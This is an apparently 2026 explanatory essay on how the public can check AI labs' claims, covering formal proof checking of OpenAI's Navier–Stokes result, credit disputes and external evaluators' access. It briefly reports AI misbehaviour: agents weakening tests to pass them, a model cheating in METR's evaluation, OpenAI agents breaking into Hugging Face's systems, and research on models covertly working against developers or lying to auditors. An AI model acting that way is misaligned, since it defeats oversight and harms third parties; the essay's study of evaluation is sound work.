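The first equation is Newton's second law for a fluid, and the second is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that in 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether it always stays smooth, or whether some part of the fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up.

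*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), a paper on a related flow, gives the exact statement of OpenAI's theorem. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force and a smooth flow that starts at rest at time 0 and satisfies

$$\sup_{t<1}\|u\|_{L^2}<\infty, \qquad \limsup_{t\to 1}\|u\|_{L^\infty}=\infty$$

The first condition keeps the fluid's total kinetic energy within a fixed limit. The second requires the fluid's top speed to grow without bound as time approaches 1. The force acts only in a limited region and for a limited time.

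The official problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. OpenAI claimed to have proved the two in which a force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that when most people refer to the problem, they mean the versions without a force, which this proof leaves open. The claim to have solved the prize problem fits the official wording, but the theorem is narrower than many readers would have assumed.

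OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a set of files in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

### What a proof checker establishes

In Lean, an author defines every object, states the theorem and writes the proof as code. When someone compiles the files, a small core program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. An author can skip a step by writing "sorry" or by adding the missing claim as a new axiom, so an outsider has to look for both. Anyone who has a computer and knows Lean can do these checks without access to the model or any trust in OpenAI.

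Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, confirmed that the files compile. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), he said mathematicians seemed to agree, on that basis, that the proof is correct.

People still have to confirm that the theorem in the files is the intended one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls this the crucial part of the work that humans must do. If the files didn't require the force to be smooth, for example, Lean would accept a proof of a much easier theorem, because smoothness was the main obstacle. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had already developed a way to make fluids blow up with rough forces. To rule out such a mistake, someone has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses.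 That takes expertise in both Lean and fluid equations, but it's much less work than following the whole proof.

### Two proofs instead of one

The Lean check covers only the Lean files. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is negative at x = 0. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the new proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

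They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the paper takes a function F, solves an equation that contains it, and limits the size of the solution $N^{-1}F$:

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

Each side measures the largest value of a function and its derivatives up to the order shown. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper's result requires m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest result in the Lean files requires m + 5, so it is weaker. The files also give a different limit on an effect of pressure and reach it by a different argument.

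Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean files prove the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That possibility matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

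The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. The publicly available GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, but the researchers had told it which passage to examine. Outsiders can therefore use a weaker public model to help check a secret model's work, as long as they confirm what it finds.

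Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They show that this is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can do in general. Their result rules out a perfect automatic translator for all texts, but experts can still compare one paper with one set of files.

### How far has outside review got?

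Mathematicians accepted the theorem much faster than they could understand the proof. Two weeks after the announcement, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers thought such AI-written papers were badly written but not unreadable. At the end of October, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. As far as public reports show, no refereed verification of the paper had appeared by early December 2026.

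OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for its Navier-Stokes proof. This is weak evidence of doubt about the proof, although The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that a company that had unambiguously solved the problem would claim the prize. OpenAI couldn't collect the money soon anyway, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, considers a solution only if it has appeared in an approved outlet, at least two years have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The earliest possible date is therefore autumn 2028.

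### What only OpenAI's records can show

OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and that GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each. None of this is visible in the proof, which could also have come from a hundred agents working for a month or from a mathematician who used a chatbot for the calculations.

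An outsider who wants to know whether the method is affordable has to work with cost estimates ranging from about $1 million to about $22 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. NPR calculated $6 million to $10 million from the price of OpenAI's best public model. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that a customer would have paid about $22 million, while *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a guess that the computing cost OpenAI about $1 million. The estimates differ partly because a company pays less to run its own model than it charges customers.

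The amount of human guidance matters more for a claim about capability. Quanta Magazine described the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

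Passing on an idea could be clerical work or the decisive step. If a hundred groups each proposed a strategy and a mathematician recognised the only promising one, the human contribution would be large even if the mathematician's message was one line long. To judge how much the humans contributed, an outsider would need the staff's prompts and the agents' 2.7 million messages about this problem, with timestamps.

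An outsider couldn't easily repeat the experiment now that the proof is public, even with access to the same model. A cleaner test would use a different open problem of similar difficulty, but nobody knows how difficult a problem is until someone has solved it.

### The dispute over credit

The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Levent Alpöge had proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Alpöge works for Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. They had worked on the problem for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August.

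Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had benefited from his and Alpöge's unpublished work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes his statement that the two had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer when he asked again about training. He also says that OpenAI eventually agreed that it had sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work.

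According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Buckmaster says he turned down two offers from OpenAI. One was to publish his partial result a day before OpenAI published its full one, and the other was to write a paper on the Navier–Stokes solution alone, without Alpöge's name on it.

OpenAI acknowledges that it decided to try its new model on all the open Millennium problems after hearing rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of them. The rumours turned out to be false. OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory" and denied asking for Alpöge's removal. He also denied that OpenAI had fed the pair's prompts or proofs to its models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI gave Buckmaster and Alpöge priority for the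 Euler result.

The proofs themselves don't settle the matter. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while Sam Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. The pair also disagree with each other. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* records that Buckmaster thinks OpenAI followed their programme, whereas Alpöge said the proof looked more like another Euler proof they had.

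A similar method is also weak evidence of copying, because both teams built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. An unusual step that appeared in both the pair's private drafts and OpenAI's proof, but nowhere in the literature, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, two models trained on mostly the same papers might find the same step independently.

OpenAI told Axios that, "while unlikely", it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. If the company can't trace that influence with its own records, outsiders have little chance. The rumour may also have helped, because someone who hears that a famous problem is close to being solved has a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it, and a mathematician starting from nothing does not. The theorem is true either way, but it is weaker evidence that the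 model can find a new idea if the data or the rumour helped.

### Hundreds of manuscripts and a million lines of code

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

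Lean is especially valuable when a model produces many proofs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes ten wrong proofs for every correct one, and that a careful reader catches 95% of the wrong ones. For every ten correct proofs accepted, the reader would also accept five of the 100 wrong ones, so a third of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If every proof also had to pass a check in Lean, almost none of the wrong ones would be accepted, provided that someone had confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended claims.

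Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first of two parts of another Millennium problem. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five outside physicists assessed it. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean version corresponded to the real problem. They published that version, about a million lines of code, but said they didn't claim to fully understand the written proof, which remained unpublished.

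The committee checked whether the formal version matches the original problem, which Lean can't do. OpenAI convened the committee, but other experts can repeat the comparison because the formal version is public. With a theory as intricate as Yang–Mills, it is easy to make mistakes in the definitions alone. By contrast, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, takes only a line to state once Lean has a definition of the function it concerns.

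On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of that hypothesis, written with Claude. He said he had chosen the approach and Claude had supplied key steps, some of which he did not yet fully understand. Maynard was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, which also says that no one outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matched the actual hypothesis. An earlier Hindustan Times article, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. Both articles could be right if the specialists checked the code but published no comparison of the formal statement with the hypothesis.

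On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper in which they claim to prove a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force, the version OpenAI had left open. Hindustan Times reported that the proof depends on a numerical certificate, a file of calculations that the pair had not yet released. Until they release it, outsiders can't complete the check, however good their software is.

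### Correct proofs that weren't new

A proof checker doesn't test whether a proof is original. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, objected that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in existing papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

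GPT-5 had still done something useful by matching obscure papers to questions that a specialist believed were open, but the claim described a different ability. Finding the mistake took someone who knew the field and the website, but he needed no access to the model. Compiling the proofs in Lean would not have exposed it, because the proofs were correct.

In May 2026, outside mathematicians reviewed an AI result on another of Erdős's questions, the unit-distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Expert reviewers can judge whether an argument is new and interesting as well as correct. They can still miss an old paper, and they can't tell from the proof alone how much help the model had. They are also much slower than Lean, so they couldn't review 722 manuscripts as thoroughly as one.

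### Software, enzymes and research papers

Few fields have a check as strict as Lean. Programmers mostly rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone thought of. Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in 2025, is a large example. Its developers used AI to port it to Rust, another programming language. Both the code and the tests are public, so anyone can compile the new version and run the tests. A careful checker would use the tests as they stood before the port, because an agent can pass a test by weakening it. The checker can also run thousands of ordinary programs on both the old and new versions and look for differences.

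If the original and the port behave the same way on every program tested, the port works for programs of that kind. It may still contain a security hole or a fault that appears only after a week of continuous use. The public history of changes shows when each piece of code was added, but not necessarily how often a programmer told the agent to start again.

Biologists can check a claimed discovery by repeating the experiment. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. Another laboratory could make the enzymes and test whether they do what Anthropic says. But a research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Experiments on the enzymes can't settle that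 objection, because it depends on what the group told Claude, when, and whether that information reached the people or the model behind the announcement.

For some research questions, no experiment or program can decide whether the answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead had the results judged by the people who knew the questions best. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two AI papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

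This is better evidence about research than an exam score, because the agents had to decide what to investigate and what their results meant. But authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to persuade that another approach is good. The sample is also only two attempts, both of which failed. By the formula behind the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%. The study shows that capable engineering doesn't guarantee acceptable research, but it is too small to show how often agents fall short.

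### The failures that outsiders don't see

A developer chooses which results to publish, so outsiders can't tell from its checked successes how often its model fails. If a model solved all 722 problems in OpenAI's October collection, its success rate would be 72% if it had tried 1,000 problems and below 1% if it had tried 100,000, but the manuscripts would look the same in both cases.

OpenAI disclosed part of this in September. It said it had tried the model on all six open Millennium problems and a few others, but it claimed a solution to only one of the six. The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, according to NPR, so more than half went to work other than Navier–Stokes.

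A developer could let outsiders count its failures by publishing a checksum of its list of problems before it starts and the list itself when it finishes. If the file also contained some random text, competitors couldn't use the checksum to confirm guesses about what the developer was working on. Outsiders could later check that the developer hadn't removed any problems from the list, but they would still have to trust that it hadn't tried the problems in private first.

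## Who can test on the public's behalf, and on what terms?

Anyone can check a published proof, but only someone with access to a model can measure how often it succeeds, and companies don't release some of their strongest models to the public. The public couldn't use OpenAI's mathematical model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon or Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when the companies announced them. Members of the public can't test such a model, however much money and skill they have, so they have to rely on an evaluator to whom the developer gives access.

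### A public test of a restricted model

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The model completed the full 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Three authentic successes in 10 attempts confirm that the model can carry out a long attack on a simulated network from start to finish. They give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. The test also doesn't show how the model would do against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

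People outside Anthropic still learned more from this test than from the company's announcement. AISI ran the attempts itself, reported how many failed, and has no model to sell. But it needed Anthropic's agreement to run the test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, explains that all such pre-release testing depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

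### Who tests, who pays and who permits

METR measures how well agents complete long tasks on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and tokens. Free tokens are valuable because even a modest test of an agent can cost thousands of dollars.

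The same page lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights outsiders can download. None of the 15 covers a closed model tested without its developer's involvement. Partnership also makes reports more timely. METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released the model, while its report on DeepSeek-R1 came 44 days after DeepSeek published the weights.

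Taxpayers fund AISI, which is best known for tests of computer security. Like METR, it needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Apollo Research, another evaluator, studies whether models deceive people or covertly work against their developers. This research concerns behaviour more than capability, but it often requires access to the same unreleased models.

Epoch AI mostly tests models that are already on sale, so it usually doesn't need special permission. Companies with an interest in the results have sometimes funded its work. OpenAI commissioned the FrontierMath problems, and OpenRouter paid for some of the usage in Epoch AI's comparison of providers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on its own games, published scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model came out, which suggests that OpenAI had given it early access.

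Academic groups rely on open weights and ordinary APIs, and often on research grants. They can publish what they like as long as they keep to the terms of use. But they normally get access to a closed model only after its release, and get no more access than any other customer.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and to wait a set period before moving between auditing and a job at one of those companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

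### What an evaluator may see

Permission to test can mean very different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. It divides access to the model into three levels, shown in the first three rows of the table.

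| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it adds to a test of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, sometimes with its full reasoning | Success rates and, with the reasoning, a way to tell a refusal from an inability |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as token probabilities or activity inside the network | More precise results from the same number of runs |
| White-box | All the model's internals, and the ability to train it further | Ways to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss |
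| Documents and logs | Training data, settings, the developer's own results and records of past runs | Context for a score, and evidence of how the developer got a result |

The names of these access levels can be misleading. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the model's unedited reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model and the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Customers got none of this, but METR's access to the model itself still counts as black-box under this scheme. The token probabilities that OpenAI's API gave any customer in March 2025 count as grey-box access.

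What an evaluator needs also depends on the claim. An evaluator with black-box access and enough time and tokens can check a claim that a model succeeds in 60% of runs, because the claim is about the model's answers. A claim that a model can't do something is harder to check, because the evaluator has to rule out refusals and poor prompts as the cause of the failure. Further training is one way to do that. To confirm that OpenAI's agents proved a theorem with little human help, an evaluator would need the logs but not the weights.

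### What kind of assurance an audit gives

Two auditors with the same access can still differ in how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit of a company's safety and security justifies:

- AAL-1 is the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system.
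- AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

So even the best outside assessments of January 2026 couldn't rule out serious deception by the company. Readers had to assume that companies weren't deceiving their evaluators, though this doesn't mean that they were.

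An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A score confirmed in September, for example, would no longer count as confirmed once the developer had updated the model.

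### Can more data make up for less access?

Auditors usually ask for more access, and companies usually resist. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examined whether auditors could ask for something else. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources. Access was how far into a model the auditor could see, from its final answer to its inner layers. Data was the number of queries or replies the auditor had. Compute was the size of the auditor's own network.

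In the first task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|$$

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, and A is that person's group. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two categories) with gaps of different sizes. For auditors of a reasonable size, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends entirely on the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them gains little from looking inside the model.

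The second task simulated a dishonest developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different query. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it would find a randomly chosen dishonest response more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made. Its score rose by 0.08 on average when it could also see the number the model's answer was based on. Access to the last inner layer added another 0.06, and access to the first added another 0.05.

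For the third task, the team used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had been told to lie in some of their replies, and the auditor had to pick out those replies. Access to the inner layer closest to the output was the most useful.

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 example replies, no inner layers | 0.90 |
| 100 example replies, one inner layer | 0.92 |
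| 3,000 example replies, one inner layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer, and with Mistral's model it could make up for it fully. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score on average, so a company could have kept most of its model hidden with little effect on the audit. But even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that the auditor hadn't trained on. For two of the models, it did no better than guessing on one of these kinds, and more data often made its performance on new lies worse.

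None of the three tasks measured capability, but two resemble problems in verifying claims about frontier AI. Estimating a success rate is like estimating the fairness gap, because the outputs contain all the successes and failures. Checking whether an API serves the model the developer announced is like catching the dishonest developer. If these comparisons hold, evaluators should ask for more runs to estimate a success rate and more access to check an API, but nobody has shown that they hold for frontier models.

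The classifiers took five numbers as input, and the largest language model was less than a tenth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Goyal and colleagues also trained their auditors using the right answers, which an evaluator of a new frontier model doesn't have. The study didn't vary how many tokens a model may use while it works, although that number greatly affected the scores of AISI's agents.

### Days instead of weeks

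Evaluators who get access often have too little time to use it well. Some told Axios that they now had days rather than weeks to study a model before its release. Earlier, AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The longest assessments those researchers found lasted more than 20 working days.

According to Axios, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers. The connection has a usage limit, which they soon reach. A test of 250 runs at 10 million tokens each uses 2.5 billion tokens. To finish it in five days, an evaluator would have to process about 350,000 tokens a minute, day and night. Four evaluators with the same plan would together need about 1.4 million tokens a minute.

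A rushed evaluation is likely to make a model look weaker than it is, because an evaluator with a few days can run a standard test but has little time to read transcripts, fix the harness and run the test again. Charnock and colleagues note that a rushed evaluator can also overestimate a model, by missing false successes that repeating and debugging the test could have exposed.

Good tests are also getting harder to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a harder version of a popular security benchmark, in which models must find serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. He would have to buy information about these for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

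Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, thinks outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before it is released. Earlier testing would also give evaluators more time, though the finished model might be more capable than the one they tested.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions, which both sides had agreed on in advance. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from their report.

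Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first offered the researchers only two days and later invited them back twice. Two of the three worked for METR and the other for a different non-profit. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment their own report called significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

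Even on these terms, the public learned things that only OpenAI's records could show, such as how many agents had taken part. But the agreed questions limited what the investigators could find, and a reader can't tell whether an eighth question would have changed their conclusions.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Goyal and colleagues cite another Anthropic announcement from that month, which said it would work with the consulting firm Accenture on such evaluations.

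On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. The details in the table come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the other announcements at length.

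| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are | Six weeks from early December, with no payment |
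| Goodfire | Training runs, seen from inside the model | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

All four assessments concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would catch them misbehaving. None of the assessors has the job of checking an announced benchmark score or a claimed discovery. METR has also proposed a way to assess how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, which would test a capability claim of great public interest, but the November plans don't include that assessment.

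Many researchers objected that this was not the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

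Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's promise. All three had been closely involved in the Hugging Face report. They may hold a grudge, but they know the company's internal records better than most critics do. They object that these terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

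OpenAI describes the programme as deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it may provide access including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

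The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about what to compare them with. In June, METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. Five months later, outsiders were to work on site with internal records. That is more access than METR had in June, but it falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

The rules on publication matter as much as those on access. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which outsiders can't test in any other way. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can use what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

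Both organisations can disclose when these limits affect their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI granted it. With such a list, readers can at least see what an evaluator tried to find out and couldn't.

### Why companies set limits

Companies that give evaluators access to their models risk leaks as well as bad publicity. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who can see a model's token probabilities can work out facts about its size and design. An evaluator who can train the model or inspect its misuse filters learns how to get around the filters, knowledge that would help criminals if it leaked. Someone who tests models for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

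Evaluations also take up staff time. Engineers have to set up secure access and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest.

Banks and drug companies face similar problems when auditors and inspectors visit. Charnock and colleagues think AI companies could probably adopt these industries' solutions, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a single employee who deals with the visitors. There are also technical tools that let someone analyse a model without seeing its weights, but they need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for the largest models.

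OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help to confirm its safety claims, protect it against blind spots and build trust.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time for the company to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. A delay is sensible when assessors find a security hole that attackers could use. But if they find that a company has exaggerated what its model can do, a delay mainly gives customers more time to rely on the claim.

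### Independence against access

Evaluators with the most access to a model have the most to lose if its developer stops cooperating. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited access to the same problem.

METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It disclosed these terms at the top of the report. METR still reported how much Sol had cheated, so OpenAI's approval evidently didn't require a flattering result. But readers can't know whether METR left anything out or softened a finding because of the terms.

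Outside testers can depend on a developer even if they don't take its money. METR and Transluce turn down payment from OpenAI, but they need it to provide access and computing power for this work. A possible acquisition can also create ties. According to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. A public body such as AISI doesn't rely on a developer for its budget, but it still has to ask for access to the model.

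An academic group with an ordinary API account can publish an unfavorable result without asking anyone's permission. But the developer can respond that the group used the wrong settings or lacked relevant information, and outsiders often can't tell who is right.

The two kinds of evaluator are therefore most useful together. If METR reports a success rate for an unreleased model, an academic group can repeat part of the test when the model goes on sale. A close match would be a reason to trust METR's other results, including those that nobody else can repeat. This works only if METR publishes enough of its method for others to repeat the test and the company sells the same model that METR tested.

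Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US companies' accounts. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor who was too lenient with one client would risk losing work from others too.

### What the law requires

A law could give evaluators a right to access that doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. But the laws that Goyal and colleagues list as requiring audits or related assessments mostly cover other matters. New York City's law covers hiring software, the European Union's Digital Services Act covers online services, and a California law of September 2026 covers children's safety with companion chatbots. Another California law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers but requires them to report only a narrow class of safety incidents. The Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify, partly because it happened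 during an evaluation.

OpenAI says its embedded assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and five other companies signed in September. The accord calls for independent assessment of safety controls, but it is voluntary.

Proposals in the United States go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of frontier companies. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane announced the company's support for four California bills, including one on a system of independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Anthropic's draft bill would require the largest developers to undergo regular outside reviews.

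Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the code doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. It mentions three standards. Charnock and colleagues believe that "best practice" corresponds to black-box access with minimal information, "the state of the art" to grey-box access with substantial information, and "more innovative processes" to white-box access with comprehensive information. On that reading, a company that releases a minor update could comply while showing evaluators little more than a paying customer sees.

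## What can someone who cannot test reasonably believe?

Whatever rights the law gives evaluators, most people will still learn what a model can do from someone else's account, which philosophers call testimony. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer also rely on testimony, because they haven't read the studies and couldn't judge the methods if they did.

### Relying on reasons one can't assess

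In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued that it can be rational to believe something because someone else has good reasons to believe it. In his example, A has such reasons, while B has only good reasons to believe that A has them, for instance because A has carried out the long inquiry that the question needs. B's belief is still rational, even if B couldn't have done that inquiry, can't judge A's evidence and perhaps can't understand it. Otherwise, he argued, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

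Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. They and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and another 50 collecting the data, and one group spent 60 more analysing about a third of the data. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team arrived at a given number in their article.

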